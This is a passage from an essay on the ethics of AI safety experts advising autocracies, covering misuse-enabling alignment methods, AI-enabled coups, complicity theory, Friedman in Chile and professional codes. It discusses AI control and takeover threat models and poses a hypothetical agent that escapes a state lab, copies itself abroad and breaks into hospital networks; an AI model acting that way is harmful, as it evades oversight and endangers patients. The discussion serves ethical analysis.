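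This argument supports governments bargaining with their safety knowledge much more than it supports a researcher offering help for nothing. The model also leaves out the risk that the ordinary AI a leader shares will include exactly what an autocracy's police want.

### Alignment methods that make misuse easier

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that some of the main methods for preventing AI accidents probably make misuse easier. The paper is about AGI that is better than people at virtually every intellectual task. If such an AGI pursues goals its designers didn't intend, it may try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it does what its designers want, they could use it to take power themselves.

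Someone who wants to use AI for a long, complicated plan needs it to follow instructions reliably. A dictator can't run a surveillance network with a system that ignores half his orders. Its unreliability accidentally gives his critics some protection, which an adviser removes by fixing the system.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine two groups of safety methods. The first, training on human or AI feedback, usually aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make the model more useful to people with dangerous aims. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but anyone who can retrain the model can undo it cheaply. The second, representation engineering, changes patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and engineers can use it to strengthen or weaken those traits.

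Ordinary users mostly rely on clever prompts to misuse a model, but its designers can retrain it or alter its internal patterns, and a government can force them to. Chinese companies already use feedback training for censorship. When an autocracy owns the model, a foreign adviser who shares these methods is teaching the people best placed to misuse them.

In principle, designers could avoid the trade-off by aligning a system with everyone's interests, but whoever controls the system could later change its goals. Some safety features make this easier. Researchers often want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them after something goes wrong, which would also let a new ruler give the system new aims.

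Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think three approaches may reduce the trade-off, though each works less well when the government itself is the danger:

- **Robustness** keeps a system's behavior stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. This can stop criminals from tricking a model, but, as with China's chatbots, it would protect censorship too.
- **AI control** limits the damage a system can do even if it is trying to evade its safeguards. Keeping an AI agent off foreign networks would protect outsiders without giving the police much. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest using more information about who uses which systems and how, which would be dangerous in the hands of a secret police force.
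- **Good governance**, such as independent risk assessments before release, can reduce accidents and misuse together. It requires assessors whom the ruler can't overrule.

An adviser to an autocracy should therefore prefer to give help that limits what an AI system can do over help that makes it follow orders more precisely. The distinction won't always be clear, but teaching a tested procedure for shutting down a runaway agent is easier to defend than teaching fine-tuning.

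Guest and colleagues use the term "bad principal problem" for the danger of aligning a system with someone who wants to misuse it. They recommend stopping malicious actors from obtaining powerful AI, for example by denying them large computing clusters. That would avoid the trade-off, but it wouldn't work against a government that already has the clusters.

### Rulers who no longer need supporters

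Misuse could also get worse as AI improves. Even dictators need soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running. These people can refuse, and a ruler who expects refusals has to moderate his demands. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how advanced AI could remove this limit by replacing these people with systems loyal to one person.

A strike would then put little pressure on the ruler, since machines could do the strikers' work. He could even replace the allies who helped him take power. Forethought also warns that such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely, because AI systems could keep pursuing his goals far into the future. Most repression under today's dictators has some chance of ending when they die or lose their supporters.

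This would require far more advanced AI than existed in April 2025, when Forethought published its analysis, including robots that could fully replace soldiers. The possibility is therefore a weak reason to refuse to repair a chatbot, but a much better reason to refuse to make an autocracy's military AI more obedient. Forethought also notes that people are less likely to use obviously misaligned AI for a coup, which supports the idea that unreliable AI gives some accidental protection.

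Forethought's remedies include training AI to follow the law and auditing it for secret loyalties, but Forethought analyzes them only for democracies. In an autocracy, the ruler may write the law that the AI is trained to follow. An audit could usefully stop an engineer from secretly taking control of the army's robots, but it would also assure the ruler that he could safely do without human soldiers.

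### When extinction outweighs who controls the AI

Some people think AI is so dangerous that it hardly matters who builds it. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes a speaker as saying of uncontrolled superintelligences that "it doesn't matter who builds them".

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue in *The Problem* that current training changes a model's outward behavior without reliably giving it the intended goals. They say a superintelligent system would then pursue other goals, even if people were in the way. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

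If MIRI is right, a dictator who built superintelligence wouldn't rule the world with it, because he couldn't control it either. Misuse would matter far less than an accident that killed everyone, including the people he oppressed. Even someone who thinks MIRI's estimate is much too high might accept a good deal of extra repression to avoid a small chance of extinction, though the permanent dictatorship Forethought describes would also be an enormous catastrophe.

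But MIRI's view is a poor argument for most safety work with autocracies. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, an adviser can't lower the accident risk much and may only make a government more confident. Suppose help reduces the chance of extinction after deployment from 0.9 to 0.8 but raises the chance of deployment from 0.5 to 0.8. Even without counting misuse, the total risk rises from 0.45 to 0.64. To keep the total at 0.45, the help would have to reduce the chance of extinction after deployment to about 0.56.

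MIRI wants governments to halt development, so its argument mainly supports help that would make a halt possible. Without making an autocracy's AI more obedient, experts could explain the danger to its leaders or work on ways for countries to check that nobody is secretly continuing.

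## Complicity, replaceability and the defence of purely technical advice

An adviser whose help lowers the total risk may still share the blame for how the government uses that help. Some advisers reply that they gave only technical advice. The American economist Milton Friedman made the best-known defence of this kind after he visited Chile in March 1975. General Augusto Pinochet had taken power there in a coup eighteen months earlier, and his government was jailing, torturing and killing its opponents.

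### Friedman's visit to Chile

*Milton Friedman in Chile* (Edwards and Montes, 2020) reconstructs Friedman's visit from archives, Chilean newspapers and interviews. The invitation came from a private foundation tied to the country's largest conglomerate, not from the government. Friedman stayed for six days, gave lectures and interviews, and spent 45 minutes with Pinochet. He blamed the 369% rise in prices in 1974 on the government printing money to cover its deficit. He recommended a "shock treatment" of cutting public spending by about a quarter and sharply slowing the printing of money. On 21 April he repeated this advice in a letter to Pinochet.

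Three days later the government announced a plan along these lines. Despite the timing, Edwards and Montes found no evidence that Friedman influenced it. A Chilean magazine had reported at the beginning of April that government experts had developed a shock treatment before he came.

The plan's supporters included the "Chicago Boys", Chilean economists who had trained at the University of Chicago, where Friedman taught. They had joined the military government as advisers and slowly gained influence, but many business leaders and some senior officers still feared abrupt change. In *Milton Friedman's 1975 Visit and the Shock Treatment*, Edwards writes that the Chicago Boys hoped Friedman would tip the balance within the military. They wanted his reputation, since they already had the ideas.

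Edwards discloses that he worked for the conglomerate's bank in the mid-1970s, and Montes directs a think tank that published the Chicago Boys' original program. They have some reason to be kind to Friedman, though they also criticize him.

Friedman faced protests for years. In June 1976 he wrote in Newsweek that he profoundly disagreed with Chile's authoritarian system. But he thought it no more evil for an economist "to render technical economic advice" to its government than for a doctor to help it "end a medical plague".

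Orlando Letelier, a minister in the government that Pinochet had overthrown, quoted and attacked this passage that August in *The ‘Chicago Boys’ in Chile*, an article in The Nation. Less than four weeks later, an agent of the dictatorship killed him and a colleague with a car bomb in Washington.

### Testing the doctor analogy

Friedman's analogy is persuasive because hardly anyone would blame the doctor. But it excuses an adviser only if the help benefits the people who are suffering, the government can use it without repression, and the adviser would help any other government in the same way.

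Ordinary Chileans certainly suffered from inflation. By 1977 it had fallen to 84%, and the economy was growing by almost 10% a year. But the treatment was harsh. Friedman had told Pinochet that the worst would last only months. According to Letelier, unemployment in Santiago had reached 18.7% by the end of 1975, compared with 3.1% in the whole country before the coup.

A doctor would normally ask the patient to consent to such a painful cure. Chile's government imposed its economic policy on citizens who could hardly object, because the regime had outlawed the main trade union federation and censored the press. Almost all plague patients would want to be cured, but economic policy has winners and losers, and the losers in Chile could not vote.

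Letelier argued that advisers could not approve of the economic plan and disown the terror, because the government could impose such a plan only by killing thousands of people, closing unions and banning political activity. He was partly right, since it is much easier to fire tens of thousands of public employees when nobody can strike. But the repression began well before Friedman's visit, and Letelier overestimated how much the policies depended on it. After Chile returned to democracy in 1990, its elected leaders kept and extended the market reforms, even though the military had imprisoned and tortured some of them. Still, the shock of 1975 would probably have been milder if Chileans could have voted against it.

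Friedman was fairly consistent about whom he would advise. He pointed out that nobody had protested when he visited the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Econlib's *Milton Friedman and Latin America* quotes his memoir on a later trip to China, which he considered more repressive than Chile. He gave the same advice there as in Chile, then wrote to Stanford's student newspaper "out of sheer deviltry" to point this out. But he objected to taking dictators' money, and reportedly stopped the University of Chicago from accepting any from the Shah of Iran on the grounds that it couldn't make such an agreement with a despot.

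Milton Friedman had more choice than a doctor in an epidemic, because he could have published his recommendations without meeting Pinochet, and Chile had plenty of economists who could explain them. But the meeting gave him some access to Pinochet. In August 1976 he wrote to Pinochet on behalf of Fernando Flores, an imprisoned former minister. The military released Flores at about that time, though nobody knows whether the letter helped.

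Friedman also spoke about freedom during the 1975 visit. By his own account, he called the regime unfree in lectures at two universities, but the censored press barely reported them. By his next visit, in 1981, Chile had fixed its exchange rate, a kind of policy he had criticized for decades, but this time he avoided criticizing it. The currency collapsed seven months later, unemployment passed 25%, and the economy shrank by 14%. Edwards and Montes suggest that he kept quiet because open criticism could have set off the crisis. That is a better reason for silence than fear of losing a contract, but Chileans still didn't get his honest opinion.

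Friedman's defenders can't use every argument at once. If the government had already chosen its plan, he bears little blame for the unemployment that followed, but he also can't be compared to a doctor ending a plague. He would have been more like a famous specialist who approves the treatment a hospital has already ordered. That approval can matter a great deal, especially if some of the staff had doubts.

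### Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), gave a talk on health in a poor country at war. A young soldier asked her afterward whether he should use a condom when he raped someone. She said yes. Her answer might protect a victim from disease, but she wondered whether it also made her complicit in the rape. *On Complicity and Compromise, Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, retells the story.

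In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) define complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. On their account, people who take part in the wrong itself are guilty of more than complicity. People whose actions could not have affected it are not complicit, though they may have done something else wrong.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarizes their theory and applies it to software. A researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others later do with it, but may not deserve blame. Consultants who customize and install a biometric database so that a regime can track innocent people are joint wrongdoers.

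How much blame a helper deserves depends on four things:

- **Badness** is how wrong the main act is.
- **Responsibility** is whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, both that the help would contribute and that the main act was wrong.
- **Contribution** is how much the help matters. It is greater if the wrong could not have happened without it, if it comes close to the wrong in the chain of causes, and if nobody can reverse it.
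- **Shared purpose** is how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants.

The summary gives a formula for combining them:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery but has no real choice, and so bears no responsibility and no blame. An adviser who hates the regime does not share its purpose, which removes the second part of the formula but not the first. Good intentions therefore reduce the blame without eliminating it. Nobody can measure these factors in real units, and the journal's reviewer calls the framework "a bit clunky". It is most useful as a list of questions that an adviser might otherwise avoid.

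Friedman would get a mixed result. The main wrong was grave, he visited voluntarily, and he knew the government was a dictatorship. But he didn't want the repression, and his advice contributed little to it if the economic plan already existed. The strongest charge against him is that he gave the plan's supporters his approval, and even this concerns the economic shock more than the torture.

The formula measures only *pro tanto* blame, which other considerations can outweigh. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a fertility doctor whose clinic pushes patients toward expensive extras that may not work. A doctor who knowingly provides them is complicit and owes a response, such as challenging the policy, playing a smaller part in it, or openly explaining why they stay. That response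 helps determine whether the doctor is to blame overall.

Lepora and Goodin therefore think that someone can be complicit and still do the right thing. They write that contributing to another person's wrong "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". They use "complicit" to mean only that someone has a case to answer, whereas many people use it as a final verdict.

### Aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps

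Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. When a Tutsi-led rebel army defeated the government, the killers fled to Zaire and Tanzania with hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians, some of whom they had threatened. Aid agencies set up enormous camps, and cholera soon broke out in Zaire.

The agencies had organized the camps along the same administrative lines as Rwanda, which left the old leaders in charge. Binet (2026), in *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995*, MSF's history of its own work, describes how those leaders drew up the food distribution lists and kept much of the food. MSF could tell they were inflating the numbers because its own vaccination lists were much shorter. The Moscow Times' *Rwanda Gangs Take Over, Aid Groups Retreat* reported UN estimates that 30 to 50 percent of the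 refugees didn't get enough help. Aid workers feared that the food was going to some 30,000 soldiers who were retraining nearby.

At first many aid workers didn't understand whom they were dealing with. Nicolas de Torrenté, who worked for MSF in Tanzania, recalled shaking hands with a mayor who turned out to be a notorious killer. He had been impressed by how well organized the refugees were. A food distribution for 150,000 people took place without a fight, and MSF vaccinated 90% of its target group against measles. He only later understood that the people who had organized the genocide were the ones keeping order.

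Lepora and Goodin say the main wrong in the camps was the use of civilians to shield the killers. The agencies neither planned nor wanted this, but they were complicit because they knew, or should have known, that their supplies strengthened the leaders. Some of their actions mattered much more than others. The worst was setting up camps that didn't separate soldiers from civilians. The leaders couldn't have hidden among the refugees or controlled the aid without that mistake, which was almost impossible to correct later. It is less certain that providing food and water during the cholera epidemic contributed, because these helped the leaders' war plans only if the leaders stole them and couldn't have managed otherwise.

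They conclude that medical help at the height of the epidemic was justified despite the complicity. They also reject the idea that the agencies had to refuse to help to keep their integrity. In other cases an agency should stay away, because the harm it contributes to would outweigh the good it does directly.

MSF's sections disagreed about where that point was. In November 1994 aid groups asked the UN Security Council to send police to separate the killers from the other refugees, but nothing happened. Binet records that MSF's French section withdrew from Zaire that month and from Tanzania in December, because the medical emergency was over and the section refused to strengthen the killers. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed. The Belgians tried to loosen the leaders' grip on the aid, while the Dutch documented abuses to persuade foreign governments to act. In July 1995 both decided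 to leave, since little had improved.

Lepora and Goodin's theory fits the French decision well, because the benefit of staying fell sharply once the epidemic ended, while the contribution to the leaders' power didn't. But the Belgian and Dutch sections also had a reasonable case for staying in November. They had specific plans for reducing the harm, and they withdrew when those plans failed. Their case would have been stronger if they had decided beforehand how much improvement they needed to see, and by when.

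### George and the argument that someone else would do it

The French section's withdrawal had less effect because other agencies went on treating refugees and, unavoidably, supplying the camps. Anyone who considers refusing to serve a bad government faces the same problem, that others may do the work anyway, and it can also become an excuse for serving.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a young chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a position in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably do the research more enthusiastically. George's family needs the money, and his reluctance might slow the work down.

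If only the consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation, to be dropped whenever other people's plans make that convenient. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, different from our responsibility for what others do if we don't stop them.

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) starts with a similar weapons scientist, who admits that his country would do better without the research but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover also examines a related excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter.

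In that example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred baked beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has clearly taken someone's lunch. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can say that he harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry again. Glover replies that we should divide the total harm among the people who caused it. Each bandit took a hundred beans each time, so he did as much harm in the second raid as in the first.

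This is a good answer to an engineer who says that he wrote only one percent of a censorship system, but not to one who says that someone else would write the same one percent if he resigned. The bandits together caused all the hunger, whereas if George refused, the laboratory would still have just as many chemists.

### Why a replacement may not be the same

The replaceability argument depends on how likely the adviser is to be replaced and how much harm the replacement would do. Suppose an adviser's work on a surveillance system would do 10 units of harm. If the adviser refuses, the government has a 90% chance of finding a less skillful replacement, whose work would do 8 units. The expected harm after a refusal is 0.9 × 8, or 7.2 units, so accepting adds 2.8 units, more than a quarter of the harm the adviser's work would do.

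In George's case the replacement would be worse. If the other person's work would do 12 units of harm, the expected harm is 10.8 if George refuses and 10 if he accepts. But accepting reduces the harm only if George is less effective than his rival. He would be deceiving his employer if he worked slowly on purpose, and he might turn out to be the better chemist if he worked honestly.

Advisers tend to become less candid over time, as Jones found in the Gulf. So a scrupulous adviser who takes a long contract hoping to tell a minister things that a replacement would leave out should expect to leave them out too after a few years.

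If a respected expert declines the surveillance job and explains why, others may also decline. Suppose this lowers the chance of finding a replacement from 90% to 60%. With the less skillful replacement, accepting the job would then add 5.2 units of harm instead of 2.8. An expert who wants others to follow has to refuse publicly, because a private refusal has much less effect on them. Acceptances can spread too, because each expert who takes such a job makes it look more normal to the next.

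Some philosophers deny that being replaceable makes any difference to complicity. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes an account on which someone who sells a murderer a gun is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere, because the seller provided a key ingredient of the actual crime. This seems right about who shares the blame. But the replaceability argument is about whether the victim would have been any safer if the seller had refused, and the account doesn't show that the victim would have been.

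Integrity is the hardest of these objections to assess. An adviser who refuses a job that someone else then does equally well has helped no dissident, and may only have kept a clean conscience. Yet most of us would think less of a person who would do anything as long as a rival was waiting to do it. People who abandon their principles whenever the calculation permits may also become worse at the calculation, because it is convenient for them to believe they are replaceable, as it is for George, whose salary depends on that belief.

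### Emergency help and a long contract

Complicity and replaceability can lead to different advice about the same work. An autocracy might make two requests of a foreign specialist. In the first, an AI agent has escaped from a test at a state laboratory, copied itself onto servers in several countries and started breaking into hospital networks. The laboratory asks the specialist to spend three days helping to find the copies and shut them down. In the second, the interior ministry offers the specialist a three-year contract to train its chatbot to follow the ministry's orders more reliably and to resist users who try to get around them.

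Suppose the main wrong in both cases is the government's repression of its critics, with a badness of 0.8 out of 1, and the specialist is fully responsible for accepting. All the numbers here are invented. The emergency work might score 0.05 for contribution, since the laboratory's staff will learn something from it, and zero for shared purpose. The blame is then 0.04, and protecting several countries' hospitals easily outweighs it. The contract might score 0.5 for contribution and 0.2 for shared purpose, because the specialist would be trying to produce the obedience that the ministry wants. The blame is then 0.6, fifteen times as much.

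Replaceability depends on who else is available, which the formula for blame leaves out.

| Request | Is an equally good replacement available? | Judged by complicity | Judged by replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | No | Little blame, easily outweighed | Strong reason to help |
| Emergency | Yes, just as quickly | Little blame | Little reason to go |
| Contract | No | Serious blame | Strong reason to refuse |
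| Contract | Yes | Serious blame | Little reason to refuse |

The two accounts mostly agree when the specialist is hard to replace. Specialists will often be hard to replace in an emergency, because few people can track down a runaway agent, and a team that arrives a day later can't undo the damage done in the meantime.

The two views differ most over the contract when a replacement is available. An adviser who cares only about the difference they make could sign it, collect the fee and perhaps give the money to the ministry's victims. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the adviser would still have to answer a serious charge of complicity. But the views are closer than they look, because Lepora and Goodin also rely mainly on consequences to decide whether complicity is justified overall. If the adviser could prove that refusing would change nothing, Lepora and Goodin might have to excuse the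 contract.

An adviser who argues that someone else would have done the job equally well loses the usual justification for signing, which is the benefit to the public. A better-trained chatbot might give fewer people instructions for making poisons, but if the argument is true, the public would have had that protection anyway. The adviser could then defend the contract only by the fee or what it paid for.

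The emergency could also turn into something like the contract. Once the copies are gone, after three days, the laboratory might ask the specialist to stay and make the agent reliable enough to use again. If the police planned to use it to search citizens' messages, the specialist would then be improving a surveillance tool. MSF's French section left the camps once the medical emergency was over, and the specialist could set the same limit before starting by agreeing to shut the agent down but not to repair it.

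## What professional codes require of an adviser

AI safety researchers have no professional code that sets some limits for all of them, as doctors and lawyers do. So a specialist who agrees to shut down a runaway agent but not to repair it has to work out that limit alone and then defend it to the laboratory. Researchers have to borrow from the codes of other fields, and most of those codes deal far more with how an expert behaves on a job than with whom the job is for.

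### The computing codes

The closest fit among professional codes is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. ACM (2018) asks these professionals to avoid harm, to avoid creating systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people", and to consider whether an assignment is advisable as well as feasible. If misuse is predictable, the code says, the best option may be not to build the system. It leaves the final decision on whether to accept an assignment to the professional's own ethical judgment.

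The ACM code does not forbid work for a police ministry. The chatbot test even fits one of the code's duties, since computing professionals should take "extraordinary care" to find risks in machine learning systems. But a tester who expects the ministry to search the chatbot's records for critics must count that as a harm too. ACM describes the code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and two conscientious members could read it closely and reach opposite decisions about working for the ministry.

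Some of the rules would work badly in an autocracy. Members who find evidence of wrongdoing in a client's confidential files may disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". If testers discover that the chatbot reports critics to the police, the appropriate authority might be the interior ministry itself. The rule about local law is more useful because it lets members break a law if they have a compelling ethical reason and accept responsibility for doing so. The code therefore wouldn't oblige them to report users even where the law did.

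IEEE, a worldwide society of engineers, has a shorter code. Members must put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, protect people's privacy, and promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. IEEE has no rule about choosing clients, but the duty to disclose could still bring a member into conflict with the ministry. If citizens are already using a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, the member might have to reveal the danger despite having agreed in the contract to keep silent.

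Both societies can punish members who break the code. ACM can send them a letter of admonishment, bar them from its conferences or publications, or suspend or expel them. Its 2022 procedures typically required complaints within 180 days of the violation. That is very short for this kind of work, since the public learned about Project Raven years after it began. IEEE (2022) allows five years, and the period can start when someone discovers the misconduct.

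Punishment under these codes seems fairly rare. Don Gotterbarn, who helped lead ACM's ethics committee, said of expulsions and other discipline under its previous code, "It didn't happen a lot" (Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018)). IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announces a five-year suspension, but for breaking the rule against harassment. ACM keeps most of its proceedings confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever disciplined anyone over a choice of client. According to *Communications of the ACM*, some people think ACM should be more open about its findings.

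IEEE's bylaws also allow the society to support engineers who risk their livelihood by following the code, for example by publishing findings in their favor. An engineer whose employer threatened to fire her for refusing to build a police filter could at least ask for such support.

### The doctors' rule on torture

Medicine has a much firmer rule. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Tokyo* (1975, last revised in 2016) bars doctors from taking part in torture, being present during it, or supplying knowledge that makes it easier. It also bars them from using their skills or a prisoner's health information to help with that prisoner's interrogation, "legal or illegal". It makes no exception for a doctor who thinks that a colleague would have helped anyway, or that a doctor's presence made the interrogation less dangerous.

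The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Tokyo* requires doctors to diagnose and treat torture victims, but forbids them to give any evaluation, information or treatment that helps the torture continue.

The declaration binds only doctors. Applied by analogy to AI researchers, it would allow them to test whether a chatbot gives out poison recipes, since that has nothing to do with torture. It would forbid them to build a tool that picks out users for the police to question, even if the questioning were lawful and they believed the tool would spare innocent people.

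In 1975 the British Medical Association wanted the declaration to mention regimes that treated political opposition as a mental disorder, but the final version doesn't, according to EBSCO. The Soviet Union was then confining dissidents in psychiatric hospitals, and psychiatrists could call this treatment. An interior ministry can similarly stretch the word "safety" to cover political questions, and a code for AI advisers would need to address this.

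The World Medical Association (WMA) can't take away a doctor's license. A 2011 WMA document recommends that the WMA encourage national associations to investigate accusations of torture, and refer cases to the authorities where appropriate. This will often fail in countries that torture, because their national associations may be afraid of the government or close to it.

### Why lawyers can represent anyone

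Advisers to autocracies would most like to borrow the legal profession's model rule that representing a client "does not constitute an endorsement of the client's political, economic, social or moral views" (American Bar Association, *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021). A lawyer must not help with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent, but may explain the legal consequences of whatever a client proposes.

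The rule exists because unpopular people need lawyers. A comment in the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* explains that nobody should go without one because their cause is controversial. Testing a ministry's chatbot differs from defending an accused murderer, who has a right to a defense and faces a prosecutor in court. The ministry has no right to a tester, and nobody argues for the citizens who use the chatbot. A rule also can't stop the public from seeing a famous tester's involvement as an endorsement.

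A lawyer could probably advise the ministry on its chatbot. The ban on assisting crime would do little to protect dissidents, because the ministry's censorship is likely to be legal in its own country. But the model rules let a lawyer withdraw if a client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. Even a court-appointed lawyer may ask to be excused if the client or cause is repugnant enough to affect the work, according to the Kansas Courts' *Rule 6.2*.

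In August 2023 the American Bar Association added a duty for lawyers to look into the facts of each job before accepting it and while it continues. It wanted to stop clients from using unsuspecting lawyers to launder money. A new party or an unusual request can trigger a fresh inquiry. A similar rule could have helped CyberPoint's staff in the UAE when DarkMatter took over the project. Opponents of the bar association's change worried about the expense, the loss of clients' trust and the risk of more discipline for lawyers.

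The American Bar Association's model rules don't bind anyone until a state or other jurisdiction adopts them (D.C. Bar, 2015). In a draft letter of April 2024, the Standing Committee on the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct (2024) knew of no state that had adopted the new duty to assess clients for crime risk. That August the association explained that lawyers must look into serious doubts about a client but don't need to remove every concern (Bloomberg Law, *ABA Says Lawyers Must Assess Would-Be Clients for Crime Risk*, 2024).

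### The UN's standard for companies

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, apply to every business, including a consultancy with two employees. A business should respect human rights even where the government doesn't and local law doesn't require it to. It should assess the risks before a project starts, repeat the assessment as things change, and consult the people who could be affected. Where it can't safely consult them, it can ask independent experts such as human rights defenders.

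What a business should do about an abuse depends on how it was involved. If the researchers build a monitoring tool for the ministry and the police use it to find critics, the researchers have contributed to the abuse and should stop. If they only tested whether the chatbot would give out poison recipes, and the police later searched its records on their own, the researchers probably didn't contribute, but the abuse may still be directly linked to their service. They should then use whatever influence they have over the ministry. If they have none and can't get any, they should consider leaving, after checking whether leaving would hurt anyone.

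Under the principles, doing good doesn't offset a failure to respect rights. The researchers couldn't defend a tool that exposes dissidents by pointing to the accidents it prevents abroad. This rule conflicts with any calculation that combines accidents and misuse into one total. It seems right for a chatbot, where the researchers can usually prevent the accident in some other way, but someone who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone will find it much harder to accept.

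No tribunal enforces the principles, and a company's legal liability depends mainly on national law. Most countries prohibit complicity in a crime. In international criminal law, the usual test is whether someone knowingly gave practical help or encouragement that had a substantial effect on the crime.

None of the five codes forbids a plain test of the ministry's chatbot.

| Code | Who must follow it | Heaviest penalty | The chatbot test |
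|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Its members, though it addresses all computing professionals | Expulsion from the society | Allowed, if the tester takes likely misuse into account |
| IEEE | Its members | Expulsion from the society | No rule on choosing clients |
| World Medical Association | Doctors | Whatever national bodies impose | No rule on testing, but by analogy a ban on helping interrogators |
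| American Bar Association | Lawyers where the rule is in force | Disbarment in some states | No rule on testing, but a lawyer could advise the ministry |
| United Nations | All businesses | None of its own | Allowed, with human rights checks before and during the work |

### The psychologists and the interrogators

A profession can also weaken its own code to please a client. In 2002 the American Psychological Association changed its ethics code to let psychologists follow the law when they couldn't resolve a conflict between it and the code. Psychologists were soon advising military interrogators at Guantánamo Bay. In 2005 an association task force, most of whose voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies, decided that this was ethical. Part of its argument was that psychologists made interrogations safer, because a psychologist who was watching could notice when the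 interrogator was starting to go too far.

The association later hired the lawyer David Hoffman to investigate. In July 2015 he reported that its officials had worked privately with Defense Department officials to keep the association's guidelines no stricter than the department's own. He thought they mainly wanted to stay on good terms with the department, an important employer of psychologists. Some of the people he criticized dispute this, and they sued him and the association for defamation.

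In August 2015 the American Psychological Association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. The ban covers attending as well as helping, so a psychologist can no longer justify being present by promising to make the interrogation safer. In 2010 the association had already barred psychologists from using the law as an excuse for violating human rights.

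AI safety researchers could easily make the same mistake, because the people who know most about advising governments are usually those who already do it. These advisers should explain how the work is done, but someone who doesn't depend on the contracts should write the rules.

### The anthropologists and the Human Terrain System

American anthropologists objected to military work much sooner, but they had no way to stop it. In 2007 the US Army's Human Terrain System began sending social scientists into Iraq and Afghanistan with combat brigades. Supporters hoped the program would save lives, since a commander who understands a feud between two villages is less likely to mistake it for an insurgency.

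That October the executive board of the American Anthropological Association announced its disapproval of the program. Villagers could hardly feel free to refuse an interview with someone who had arrived with armed soldiers, and researchers couldn't rule out that the army would use the answers to choose targets. In 2009 a commission of the association concluded that the program wasn't a legitimate form of anthropology.

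The association doesn't judge complaints against individual anthropologists, so it couldn't punish those who joined. The army could also hire from other disciplines, and most of the program's social scientists weren't anthropologists. The program continued until 2014. The objections may have made recruiting harder, although the program had many other problems.

The psychologists and the anthropologists were working for the military of a democracy, so a code that restricted only work for autocracies would not have covered either case. Nor would it have helped Anthropic decide whether to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance. Rules about particular uses, such as interrogation or tracking critics, work under any kind of government, and members don't have to agree first on whether a country still counts as a democracy.

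### A code for companies under state pressure

Internet companies developed a code after governments forced them to hand over information. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account data that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a foreign website about orders to censor news around the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 2008 Yahoo, Google and Microsoft joined human rights groups, investors and academics to launch the Global Network Initiative.

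The initiative's member companies promise to protect free expression and privacy when a government demands that they remove content or reveal who wrote it. They should ask for the demand in writing, read it as narrowly as they can, and challenge it if it seems unlawful. Independent assessors regularly examine each company's procedures and a sample of cases, and the initiative's board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort. This outside review makes the promise much stronger than one that each company checks for itself.

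Still, the code doesn't require a company to leave a country or break its laws, so a narrow, properly signed order could get a dissident identified. Secret orders are another weakness. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left the initiative in 2013 because surveillance law in the United States, also a democracy, prevented companies from telling even their partners what they had given the government.

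Much of this would suit a company that runs a public chatbot and receives police requests for its users' conversations. It fits the interior ministry's offer less well, because the researchers can decline, which Yahoo couldn't do once it held the data in China.

### What AI organizations have adopted

As of early December 2026, no AI safety organization or leading AI company appears to have published a rule on which governments its staff may advise. Several companies, including Anthropic, restrict who can use their products and for what. Those rules govern access to a model, so they don't cover an engineer who spends three days teaching an interior ministry how to recognize disguised questions. A rule like McKinsey's, which bars work for most police and intelligence agencies in non-democratic countries, would cover that engineer.

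The law leaves similar gaps. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act bans certain systems but allows companies to export them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, has exemptions for national security, and an interior ministry could describe almost any of its work that way.

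### What a license adds

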